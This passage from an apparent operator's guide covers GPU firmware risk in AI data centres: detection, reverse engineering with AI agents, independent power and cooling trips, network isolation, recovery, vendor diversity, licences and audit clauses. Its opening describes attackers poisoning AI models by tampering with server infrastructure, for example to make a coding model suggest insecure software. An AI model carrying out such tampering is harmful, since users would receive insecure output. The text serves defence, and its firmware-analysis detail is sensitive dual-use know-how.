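In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) identifies the server that runs the model, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target, so an attacker may not need to break the GPU's signed firmware. Geller also warns of subtler changes, such as making a coding model suggest insecure software.

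Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the danger (see the first section), and the demonstration does not show how hard it is to gain the necessary access.

An operator can look for such changes by asking the model a fixed set of questions, with randomness turned off, and comparing the answers with those from a separate, trusted machine. This test will miss a change that affects only one subject if none of the questions touches on it. Reading the weights back from memory and comparing them with the original file is more thorough, provided that the program that reads them does not depend on the compromised component.

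### AI agents and programs without source

Reading the code is the best way to find a trigger that nobody would think to test, and AI has made this easier. The strongest recent example in firmware is the 18-year-old start-up error described earlier. Google's AI found it in May 2026 and Anthropic's found it in early September, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Both had the source code, so this doesn't show how well they would do without it.

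A compiled program contains the same instructions as its source but lacks most of the names and comments that explain them. Engineers use a disassembler to turn the file into readable instructions and a decompiler to reconstruct something like source code. Dragon Sector spent months on such work. The 39-megabyte GSP file would hold roughly ten million instructions if it were all code, far too many for a small team to read. AI agents can run these tools, suggest what each function does, and search for code that checks dates, places or serial numbers. An agent could start with the differences between two versions.

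An operator can measure how reliable an agent is before trusting it. Engineers take firmware with published source, add a harmless rule that depends on the date, compile it, strip the symbol names and ask the agent to find the rule. After about 20 trials with different rules, they will know roughly how often the agent misses a rule or reports one that doesn't exist. If the agent then reports a suspicious condition in real GPU firmware, they can create that condition on a spare server and measure what happens.

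Signing and encryption affect this work differently.

| Protection | Can an agent read the code? | Will the GPU run a changed version? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | Yes | No |
| Signature and encryption | No, without the key or a decrypted copy | No |

If firmware is signed but not encrypted, engineers can study the file and may be able to run parts of it in a simulator that skips the signature check. Strong encryption prevents this analysis, and even a better AI model could not interpret the encrypted file. Engineers would need the key or the decrypted code, either from the vendor or from the chip through a flaw or a physical attack.

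Engineers can usually tell whether firmware is encrypted. An encrypted file contains no readable words and does not shrink when compressed. A file that is already compressed looks much the same, so they should try to unpack the file before concluding that it is encrypted. They should also check each part of a package separately, since it can contain both readable and encrypted programs. Whether the operator may legally reverse-engineer the code depends on the firmware's licence and the operator's country.

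If the important part of the firmware is encrypted, agents can still read the open kernel driver, sort through the log of commands to the GSP, and search months of power and speed measurements for a pattern that people have missed.

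## Limit the harm that unreviewed firmware can do

An operator that cannot rule out a hidden rule in its GPUs' firmware can still limit the damage if something triggers it. Chemical plant operators face a similar problem with control systems that might fail in ways nobody foresaw, so they make sure the equipment that prevents accidents works even when the control system does not.

### Protection that does not rely on the controller

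A plant's control system keeps temperatures and pressures within their normal range, and its safety system shuts the process down if they reach dangerous values. The first edition of IEC 61511, the standard for such safety systems, required the two systems to be separate enough that the control system could not undermine the safety system, unless the control system also met the standard (IEC (2003)). It also normally required a manual stop, such as a push button, that bypasses the safety system's computer. The current edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), still has a clause on failures that disable several protections at once.

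The 2003 edition also does not allow a plant to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If an operator applied this figure to each of the 1,250 servers in a 10,000-GPU cluster, it would have to plan for a dangerous failure every 80 hours. This is a cautious planning assumption, not a measured failure rate, and the standard does not bind data centres.

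Chemical engineers call a protection of this kind an independent protection layer. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines it as one that can stop an accident without being affected by whatever started the accident or by any other layer. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) says a complete layer has to "detect – think – do". A rack meter that signals the GPUs to slow down would not qualify, because the "do" step depends on the GPUs' firmware.

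Shared parts can undo most of the benefit of a second layer. Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 emergencies, and a part they share fails with probability c and disables both. The chance that both layers fail is

P = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' own failure probabilities. With nothing shared, P is 1 in 10,000. If c is only 1 in 1,000, P rises to about 11 in 10,000.

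GPU servers have shared parts of this kind. Some power supplies and fans have their own firmware, and on the DGX B200 the operator updates the power supplies through the same BMC as the GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). An attacker who controlled the BMC might therefore be able to interfere with both. A watchdog from the same vendor as the GPUs has a similar weakness. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) describes NVIDIA's new Sentry as a hardware-based watchdog for AI agents, but Sentry would not give an operator protection independent of NVIDIA.

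### What breakers and temperature trips can stop

The protections in the table work regardless of what the GPU reports. The GPU's own thermal slowdown and shutdown also help, but they are part of the equipment the operator is guarding against.

| Protection | What it responds to | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Current through the breaker | Short circuits and lasting overloads | Power above the operator's cap but below the breaker's rating |
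| Separate rack meter and power switch | Power entering the rack | Servers that ignore their caps | Very short spikes |
| Coolant or air trip | Flow and temperature outside the GPU | Overheating when cooling fails | A hot spot inside a chip |
| Emergency power-off button | A person's decision | Any visible electrical or thermal danger | Anything that happens before someone presses it |

None of these measures can stop firmware from slowing or falsifying computation, because a GPU that produces wrong results can draw normal power at a normal temperature. The operator has to use the tests in the previous section to detect this.

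A breaker is also a poor substitute for a power cap. Suppose a rack has a 60 kW breaker and four servers, each capped by the operator at 12 kW, for a total of 48 kW. After a faulty update, the caps stop working and each server draws 14 kW. The total is now 56 kW, which is too low to trip the breaker. Across 100 such racks, however, the extra 800 kW could trip a larger breaker upstream and cut power to all of them.

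A separate meter could switch off one server in any rack that stays above 50 kW. This would bring the rack down to 42 kW and keep three of the four servers running. If all 100 racks did this at once, demand would fall by 1.4 MW, which could itself disturb the power supply. The operator should therefore give the racks slightly different delays.

Cooling failures leave less time. A litre of water that absorbs 10 kW of heat warms by about 2.4°C per second, so water at 45°C would reach boiling point in about 23 seconds. If the water has stopped moving, a temperature probe further along the pipe may not detect the heat. A liquid-cooled server therefore needs a flow sensor as well as a temperature sensor, and both should cut the power directly rather than through the BMC.

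Every false trip interrupts a tenant's work. IEC 61511 requires plants to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips. Plants often use three sensors and act only when at least two agree. A GPU operator can do the same where an interruption would be expensive.

### Triton attacked the safety system itself

In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of an industrial plant (MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022)). They gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, then tried to reprogram them. Some controllers went into a failed safe state and shut down the industrial process, which led the owner to investigate, according to a report by the security company FireEye quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017). The attackers seem to have wanted to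 cause physical damage (CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*).

Without that shutdown, the plant might have kept running with no working protection, and nobody would have noticed until an emergency. The controllers had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but somebody had left the switch in the position that allows it.

Many modern breakers and rack power strips have network connections and firmware too. An operator should choose models whose trip settings can be changed only at the device, or disable remote changes. It should also put these devices on a different network from the BMCs, with different administrator accounts, and regularly test that they trip.

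The 61508 Association (2023), an industrial safety group, reports that older safety systems were typically isolated from the control system, but integrated systems are increasingly common. Designs that run safety and control functions on the same controller are still rare, and some of them use separate processors of different types to keep some independence. A data centre with a simple mechanical breaker does not need this kind of integration.

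### Isolate the management network

Limiting who can send commands to the firmware leaves fewer ways to trigger harmful behavior in it. NVIDIA's *Security*, a page of the DGX B200 manual, recommends connecting the BMC to a dedicated management network behind a firewall and using a secure route, such as a VPN, for remote access. NVIDIA's reference design for a B200 cluster has separate switches for out-of-band management (NVIDIA).

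A separate cable is not enough, because the server's operating system can also reach the BMC through an internal connection. NVIDIA's update tool can use this connection when it runs on the server, and so could an intruder who controls the operating system and has a BMC password. The example commands in NVIDIA's guide use "admin" as both the user name and the password, so it is worth checking that nobody copied those credentials into a real configuration. If tenants control the whole server, the operator should disable the internal connection where the server allows it.

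The BMCs do not need a route to NVIDIA to receive updates. The operator can bring the files in itself:

1. A computer outside the management network downloads the package from NVIDIA's customer portal.
2. An engineer checks the signature or published fingerprint and compares the contents with the approved change.
3. The engineer copies the package to a server inside the management network. For GB200 racks, NVIDIA's instructions already tell operators to copy signed packages to their own cluster management server (NVIDIA).
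4. That server sends the package to the BMCs.

NVIDIA encrypts DGX B200 firmware but does not specify which components are encrypted, so an operator that wants to examine the code in a particular file should ask NVIDIA whether that file is encrypted.

Isolation has gaps as well. Even if the BMC is completely cut off, a command could reach a passthrough GPU via the tenant's virtual machine, which usually has an internet connection. Isolation also doesn't stop a rule already in the firmware from taking effect, like those in the Polish trains.

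A complete block could interfere with attestation, which may need NVIDIA's revocation and reference-value services unless the operator keeps local copies. It could also stop servers from reporting to Fleet Intelligence, which cloud companies outside the US may have to allow. The operator can allow both kinds of traffic through a relay that accepts connections only from approved servers and forwards them only to the required services. The relay can also keep the traffic records described in the previous section. The BMCs can stay disconnected, because the operator's own verifier can collect their measurements and contact NVIDIA for them.

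### The disputes over Chinese power inverters

Solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current, are an example of equipment in the field that vendors can reach remotely. Manufacturers build in this access for updates and maintenance, and utilities typically use firewalls to stop the inverters from communicating directly with China, according to Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters*.

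In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication equipment inside some Chinese inverters. Such equipment could bypass a utility's firewall. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said batteries from several Chinese suppliers contained similar devices, including cellular radios. Reuters could not establish how many devices the experts had examined. pv magazine could not verify the report (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025), and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" (*Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, 2025). An undocumented radio might be an ordinary part that the manufacturer forgot to list or left in from another model.

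There is better evidence that inverters can lock out their owners. In November 2024, owners in the US and elsewhere found that some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye had stopped working and displayed a message to return them to the supplier. Deye blamed an automatic check for inverters used in countries where it had not authorised their sale, and denied that anyone had switched them off by hand. Another company, Sol-Ark, sold Deye-made inverters in the US under its own brand, so a dispute over sales territory is a more likely explanation than sabotage.

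Lithuania's parliament passed a law that same month to block remote access from countries it considers a threat, including China, to the control systems of solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW. The rule applied to new sites from May 2025 and gave existing sites another year. Owners can keep Chinese equipment if they cut the remote connection.

| Case | Established | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
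| Undocumented devices, 2025 | Reuters' sources described them | How many there were, what they did and why they were there |
| Disabled inverters, 2024 | Some owners lost the use of their inverters | How many, and whether a person or an automatic check locked them |
| Lithuania's law | Remote access from certain countries is illegal at larger sites | How well it works if a device has a hidden connection |

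The German broadcaster DW reports that nobody is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. But Chinese manufacturers supplied the inverters for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity, and Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told DW that control of about 10 gigawatts could cause major disruption. His organisation represents competitors of the Chinese companies, so it has an interest in the warning.

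Like Lithuania, GPU operators can keep the hardware but block the vendor's remote access. To look for hidden remote connections, they can extend the isolated-server test described earlier by opening a server to compare its parts with the vendor's list and scanning for radio signals while it runs.

### Recovery, and whether it needs the vendor

If these protections fail, the operator has to get its machines back into service. NIST's SP 800-193 guidelines divide firmware resiliency into protection, detection and recovery. The final version appeared in 2018 (NIST), but the rules below come from the 2017 draft, which lists GPUs among the devices that need them (Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*).

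| Function | Aim | Example in a GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Prevent unauthorised changes to firmware and critical settings | Signature checks |
| Detect | Notice corrupted firmware or settings | A check by the root of trust at start-up |
| Recover | Restore firmware and settings to a state of integrity | Reinstallation from a protected copy |

Under the draft, recovery must remain possible after an attack corrupts the running firmware. A device can restore itself or rely on another device in the same machine. Administrators should be able to start a recovery themselves, and it should not restore an old version with a known security flaw.

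"Integrity" here means that the firmware is authentic and uncorrupted. If the vendor's official release caused the problem, recovery may reinstall that same release. The operator then needs an earlier version that the GPU still accepts.

Recovery can also undo the operator's precautions. The draft requires that devices can be reset to factory defaults, and a reset might remove power caps, passwords or network restrictions. The operator should restore its approved settings before reconnecting a recovered server.

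Whether a GPU can recover without NVIDIA depends on what has failed.

| Problem | What the operator can do alone |
|---|---|
| Damaged GSP firmware file on the server's disk | Reinstall the driver from its own archive |
| A faulty version in flash, on a GPU that still starts | Install another signed version, if the GPU accepts it |
| An interrupted update | Retry while the BMC and the root of trust still work |
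| Damaged flash that the root of trust cannot repair | Probably nothing except replace the GPU or the tray |
| A fault in every signed version | Reduce the GPU's workload or switch it off until NVIDIA releases a repair |

Interrupted updates are a risk, and NVIDIA warns that a heavy workload during an update can leave a component unusable. *Troubleshooting an Unsuccessful Firmware Update* advises operators to try again but gives no procedure for restoring a GPU that no longer responds. NVIDIA's B300 instructions include a step to check that the new firmware has finished copying in the background (NVIDIA). An operator should ask whether the GPU tray switches automatically to its second firmware copy when the first is damaged, and test this on a spare tray if NVIDIA supports the test.

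Users of smaller NVIDIA machines have had trouble recovering them. *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize* describes a desktop system whose GSP firmware would not start after the owner had to force the machine off while it was loading a large language model. Disconnecting the power several times and reloading the driver did not help. According to the owner, a machine with a similar problem was returned to NVIDIA after system recovery failed. The cause may have been damaged hardware, and data-centre GPUs may recover better, but an operator needs spares in case they do not.

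An operator can prepare for an emergency by storing every approved package offline and practising a full recovery with the internet disconnected. The operator can then recover without NVIDIA's servers, though it still depends on firmware that NVIDIA has already signed.

### A fleet from two vendors

IEC 61511 tells plants to consider diversity between protection layers, because identical equipment can fail in the same way at the same time. The same reasoning applies to a fleet of GPUs that all run one signed firmware image. An operator could buy half its accelerators from NVIDIA and half from AMD, or rent some of Google's TPUs.

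Suppose each vendor has a 2% chance per year of a firmware failure that stops all its accelerators, and that the failures are independent.

| Fleet | Chance of losing half | Chance of losing everything | Average loss of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Two vendors, half each | 3.92% | 0.04% | 2% |

The average loss stays the same and the operator has trouble almost twice as often, but the chance of losing everything becomes 50 times smaller. This is a good trade for a hospital service that can run on half its capacity, but is worth much less to a company with one training job that needs every GPU.

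A second vendor also gives the operator an alternative if the first refuses to sell or withdraws support, and lets the operator compare outputs from different chips. But the two vendors' servers may share BMC software, network cards or power supplies, and the same export rules can affect both. An operator that wants to avoid shared firmware has to compare the full firmware lists of both servers.

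Software is usually the largest burden of splitting a fleet between two vendors. Programs written for CUDA need changes and fresh testing before they run well on another vendor's accelerators, and a large training job is hard to divide between the two types of hardware. The operator also needs two baselines, two sets of spares and engineers who know both systems. Firmware trials also take up a larger share of each half of the fleet. The 417-GPU trial described earlier uses about 4% of a 10,000-GPU fleet but about 8% of a 5,000-GPU one.

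For most operators, a smaller second fleet makes more sense than an even split between two vendors. It need only be large enough for the services that must not stop. The operator should run those services on it regularly, because software that has never run on the second vendor's chips is unlikely to work in an emergency. An operator that cannot afford a second fleet can keep some GPUs on the previous approved firmware until the new version has proved reliable. This costs little and protects against a bad update, but not against a fault in both versions or the vendor ending support.

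## Obtain audit rights by contract and law

Some of the checks in earlier sections, such as decompiling the GSP file or showing the source code to a reviewer, need the vendor's permission or a law that makes permission unnecessary. The operator should first read the licence it accepted when installing the driver, because that licence may cancel an audit right it thought it had bought.

### NVIDIA's licence terms

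The table compares two NVIDIA agreements. The *Driver License Agreement* of February 2025 covers the driver and has rules for firmware. The longer *Software License Agreement* covers NVIDIA's vGPU, AI Enterprise, attestation and networking software (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Subject | Driver License Agreement | Software License Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Banned for anything supplied in binary form | The same |
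| Updates | NVIDIA may supply them "at its option" | Normally part of a subscription; the customer may decline them at its own risk |
| Data collection | Configuration data, on Windows | Configuration, installed applications, performance and usage, partly to check compliance |
| Termination | Automatic and without notice after any breach | Written notice, usually with 30 days to repair a breach, or five for an unpaid bill |
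| NVIDIA's maximum liability | $5 | Generally 12 months' fees, or $100 for free software |
| Audits | Customer must help NVIDIA verify compliance | NVIDIA may audit the customer, normally once a year at most |

Neither agreement lets the customer audit NVIDIA.

The data-centre driver may have different terms, since NVIDIA says separate terms accompany it. An operator should read the licence file in its own driver package and store it with the baseline.

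Termination is the harshest term in the driver licence. If one engineer decompiled the GSP file, the operator could lose the right to use the driver on every GPU it owns. The licence also ends if the operator takes part in legal proceedings against NVIDIA over the software, so an operator that sued over a harmful update would have to stop using the driver. A court might refuse to enforce this, but few operators would want to risk shutting down a data centre to test it.

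Under the Software License Agreement, NVIDIA may suspend the software if a payment from the customer or an authorised reseller is overdue. An operator that has paid its reseller on time should therefore get a written promise that the reseller's debts cannot interrupt its licences.

In the same agreement, NVIDIA warrants that "to its knowledge" its paid products contain no time bombs or disabling code that would make them unusable. The warranty applies to software sold under the agreement, but it may not extend to GPU firmware. It does not mention code that only slows the product down, and the remedy is repair, replacement or a refund of unused fees.

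Another clause bars customers from disclosing benchmark or performance results for this software without NVIDIA's permission, with some exceptions that NVIDIA publishes. Operators that want to pool test results, as suggested earlier, should get that permission first.

NVIDIA has separate terms for attestation, last modified in September 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Commercial use requires a paid licence, while development is free. An operator that stores attestation data to serve its tenants must publish how often it refreshes the data and tell tenants promptly when NVIDIA revokes something. The operator must not block tenants from using NVIDIA's service directly, so the network relay described in the previous section has to allow direct access.

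### Reverse engineering in US and EU law

An older licence from NVIDIA (2024) made an exception for reverse engineering where the law requires one. The two current agreements have no such wording, but a licence cannot remove every right the law gives a user.

In the US, courts have allowed companies to copy and decompile a program when they had no other way to learn how to make their products work with it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans breaking encryption and other technical locks on copyrighted works. It has a permanent exception for making an independently written program work with the locked one. The Librarian of Congress has also exempted good-faith security research, most recently in October 2024 for three years.

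These exceptions do not override a contract. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced a licence's ban on reverse engineering even though copyright law might have allowed it. An operator could therefore comply with the DMCA and still lose its licence to use the vendor's driver software.

EU law protects the user better. Under the Software Directive of 2009, anyone with the right to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it. They may also decompile the parts needed to make another program work with it, if the information is not readily available elsewhere. A contract cannot remove either right. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors, even by disabling a faulty function, although the contract can regulate how the buyer does this. However, the buyer could not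 install the correction on a GPU without NVIDIA's signature.

| Activity | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Measure power and speed | Allowed unless a contract forbids it | Protected against contrary contract terms |
| Decompile to make the operator's own tool work with the firmware | Often allowed by copyright law, but a contract can forbid it | Protected if necessary |
| Decompile to find a security flaw | DMCA exemption until October 2027, but a contract can forbid it | No general exception; the right to correct errors may help |
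| Decompile to find a hidden commercial limit | Exceptions fit poorly | Exceptions fit poorly |

The last row matters most for an audit. A clock limit that the vendor added to reduce warranty claims is neither a security flaw nor an obstacle to interoperability, so an operator looking for one may have no legal exception to rely on. Both NVIDIA agreements specify Delaware law, and a European operator needs legal advice on whether its EU rights override that choice. Newag's lawsuit against the hackers who examined its trains shows that a manufacturer may sue even after researchers find real locks in the software.

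### Which laws on critical equipment apply

None of the laws in the table gives an AI data centre a general right to read GPU firmware.

| Law | Does it cover an AI data centre today? | Does it cover a GPU vendor today? |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-013, for the North American grid | No, unless the operator is also a registered grid company | No; grid companies pass requirements on by contract |
| UK Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | No, unless it provides a public network or service | Not directly |
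| German rules on critical components | Only if it uses a component that the rules define as critical | Only if it makes one |
| EU NIS2 directive | Yes, for most sizeable cloud and data-centre providers | Mainly through its customers' contracts |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | It benefits as a user | Yes, if it sells in the EU; main duties start in December 2027 |

### The North American grid rules

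CIP-013, NERC's standard on supply-chain risk, requires a power company to have a plan for buying equipment for its more important control systems. The plan must cover how the vendor reports security incidents and known flaws, how the two companies coordinate their response, how the buyer checks that software is genuine, how it controls the vendor's remote access, and how it learns when a vendor's employee should lose that access.

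The standard requires the power company to have a process but doesn't require the vendor to agree to anything. It expressly excludes contract terms and the vendor's performance, so a company can comply even if the vendor refuses. Vendors that sell to the grid still have to expect the same questions from many customers. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of US power companies, has published model contract language covering these questions, which a GPU operator can adapt.

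FERC ordered NERC in September 2025 to strengthen the supply-chain standards, but high electricity use alone does not require a data centre to follow CIP-013 or the change control standard, CIP-010. That could change, because on 16 July 2026 FERC told NERC to write mandatory standards for "computational loads", which include data centres. The order imposes no immediate duties on them, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). NERC has until 31 December 2026 to file the first standards. It must also change its procedures so that it can register data centres, as *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) explains.

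Under its first draft criteria, NERC would register sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kV and have more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). 20 MW would supply about 11,000 GPUs at the per-GPU power use of the Meta site described earlier. The threshold may change, because NERC is revising the criteria after comments on the draft, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026).

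Until then, NERC acts through the companies it already regulates. In May 2026 it issued an alert requiring them to report by 3 August on how they were handling large computing loads, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) describes a separate guideline that also addresses data centres and equipment makers but is not binding.

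FERC is concerned with how large loads react to voltage and frequency disturbances, so the new standards may not mention firmware. They could still help an operator negotiate with its GPU vendor. If the operator has to guarantee how fast its demand on the grid will rise and fall, it needs the vendor to promise that an update will not change the ramp rates without notice.

### British and German telecom rules

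The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 makes providers of public telecom networks and services responsible for reducing security risks, including those from suppliers. Regulations from 2022 set out the duties, and a code of practice gives detailed measures, including a method for assessing how a vendor develops and maintains its products. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a provider up to 10% of its turnover, so a provider asking a vendor for evidence can cite the penalty it could face without that evidence. The government consulted on changes to the code in 2025, so operators should check for the latest version before copying its measures.

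The Act does not cover a company that only rents out GPUs, but it could cover GPUs that a telephone company uses to run its mobile network. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would regulate most data centres with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators should check which of the bill's duties are in force.

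Germany went further in 2021 by requiring telecom operators to notify the interior ministry before they first used a critical component. The manufacturer had to explain in a declaration how it ensured that the component could not be misused for sabotage or espionage. The ministry could forbid the component. In 2024, the government and the mobile operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the core of 5G networks by the end of 2026.

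A new German security act replaced these provisions in December 2025 and kept the ministry's power to prohibit components. Germany already treats large data centres as critical infrastructure, but an accelerator falls under these rules only if the government classes it as a critical component. The manufacturer's declaration from the old provisions is still a useful model for a contract. But the manufacturer is describing its own product, so the buyer needs a way to test the description.

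### Audit reports under the EU's NIS2 directive

European cloud and data-centre companies can argue more directly for audit rights under the NIS2 directive. A 2024 implementing regulation requires them to include security terms in supplier contracts where appropriate. These terms include prompt notice of incidents, vulnerability handling, and a right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports.

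The duty falls on the operator, and "where appropriate" leaves room for a vendor to refuse. The regulation also concerns direct suppliers, which for many operators means the server maker, not NVIDIA. But an operator can tell either company that a regulator expects it to ask, and that it will have to record a refusal as a risk.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately. A GPU and its driver fit this description. AMD expects its processors with security features to be in Class I of the Act's "important" products, which face stricter rules on proving compliance. A TPU that Google only rents out from its own data centres is probably outside the Act.

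Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and the authorities may do so if the manufacturer is too slow. These duties cover older products, such as an H100 bought in 2023. They continue after support ends, but manufacturers do not have to search their past products for flaws, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

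The main duties start on 11 December 2027, a timetable that NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave in September 2026.

| Duty from December 2027 | How it helps an operator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate security updates from other changes | Allows a fix without a new speed limit | Only "where technically feasible" |
| Publish descriptions of fixed flaws | Makes urgent updates easier to judge | Does not cover changes in performance |
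| Keep each security update available for at least 10 years | Helps with recovery | The GPU may still refuse an old version |
| Handle flaws for at least five years | Makes the useful life easier to plan | Shorter if the product's expected life is shorter |
| List the software components | Shows which outside code the firmware contains | Need cover only the top level, and the manufacturer decides whether users see it |
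| Give regulators internal documents on request | Lets someone outside the vendor check its claims | The operator cannot make the request |

These duties do not apply to products sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies them later. An operator signing a large order now should therefore ask for the 2027 terms in the contract.

The Act concerns security, so an official update that lowers the clock speed would not be a reportable incident merely because it reduced the operator's capacity. The operator needs a contract to cover that kind of change.

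### Six clauses worth asking for

A lawyer would have to adapt these drafts, but the wording shows what each clause should achieve.

1. **Notice of changes.** "Thirty days before each release, the vendor will list every change that affects power, speed, temperature limits, sharing, remote access or the oldest version the device accepts, and give the reason. For an urgent security fix, it may send the list with the release."
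2. **Component list.** "With each release, the vendor will list every program in the package, the processor that runs it, its version and hash, and the outside code it contains."
3. **Public review report.** "For each release, an independent reviewer will publish a report that gives the firmware's hash, the parts reviewed and the problems that remain."
4. **Remote functions.** "The vendor has listed every way in which anyone outside the customer's organisation can locate, read, slow, lock or disable the device. There are no others. The vendor will repeat this declaration for each release."
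5. **Source code in escrow.** "A neutral agent will hold the source code and build tools, and will build each release to check that they are complete. The customer will receive them if the vendor ends support or closes."
6. **Right to test.** "The customer and its contractors may measure, log and decompile the firmware to check its security and behaviour. They may share the results after giving the vendor 90 days to reply. This clause overrides any licence term."

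| Clause | What it would reveal | How a breach would show | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Limits that the vendor changed deliberately | Regular tests find a change that the notice omitted | Large cloud companies; groups of smaller buyers |
| Component list | Outdated code and programs missing from the baseline | Someone unpacks the file and finds an unlisted program | Large buyers; customers of vendors that already prepare one for the EU |
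| Public review report | Remaining flaws, and which processors nobody reviewed | No report appears, or the hash does not match | The largest buyers, with benefits for everyone |
| Remote functions | Kill switches, tracking and remote access | Traffic records or a code review reveal another function; otherwise perhaps only its use | Governments and the largest cloud companies |
| Escrow | Whether the source is complete | The agent cannot reproduce the release | Large buyers; customers of small vendors |
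| Right to test | Whatever the firmware lets testers find | The vendor blocks the tests or threatens legal action | Large buyers; universities and other research partners |

The remote-functions clause is hard to enforce by testing, but a false written declaration could amount to fraud, and NVIDIA's Software License Agreement lifts its liability limits for fraud. Requiring a new declaration for each release also helps if a government orders a vendor to add a function and keep it secret. The vendor might then be unable to sign, and the missing declaration would be a warning.

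An operator with the source code would still need a way to sign its repairs, and the vendor cannot safely share the key that signs firmware for everyone's GPUs. If the hardware supports it, the vendor could instead sign a file that makes GPUs with certain serial numbers accept the operator's key, and place that file in escrow with the source code. An operator of NVIDIA GPUs would most likely need the file because NVIDIA had stopped supporting an old model that still works. Bankruptcy is a more realistic danger with a small vendor than with NVIDIA.

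### Make the clauses binding

These clauses may have no effect if the operator writes them into a purchase order, because both NVIDIA agreements declare extra terms in purchase orders void, and both sides must sign any change to the driver licence. The operator therefore needs a signed amendment that names the licence it overrides. A server maker that sells to the operator can promise to forward notices and reports, but it cannot waive NVIDIA's ban on reverse engineering.

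The amendment also needs its own remedy. Suppose an undisclosed update slows 10,000 GPUs by 5%, the equivalent of losing 500. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the operator loses $1,000 an hour, or $24,000 a day. Under the driver licence, NVIDIA's total liability would be $5, and the licence excludes lost revenue anyway. A better clause would set a credit for each percentage point of lost speed, measured by a test both sides agree on before delivery.

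Only a few buyers can insist on all of this. In 2025, OpenAI placed an order so large that AMD granted it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares if the two companies met certain targets. By contrast, NVIDIA can require a smaller cloud company outside the US to report through Fleet Intelligence, partly because of export rules.

A small operator should start by asking for notice of changes and the right to test. The vendor already knows what it changed, and neither clause requires it to hand over source code. If NVIDIA refuses, the operator can ask AMD or a smaller vendor that wants the sale, or join other buyers in one tender.
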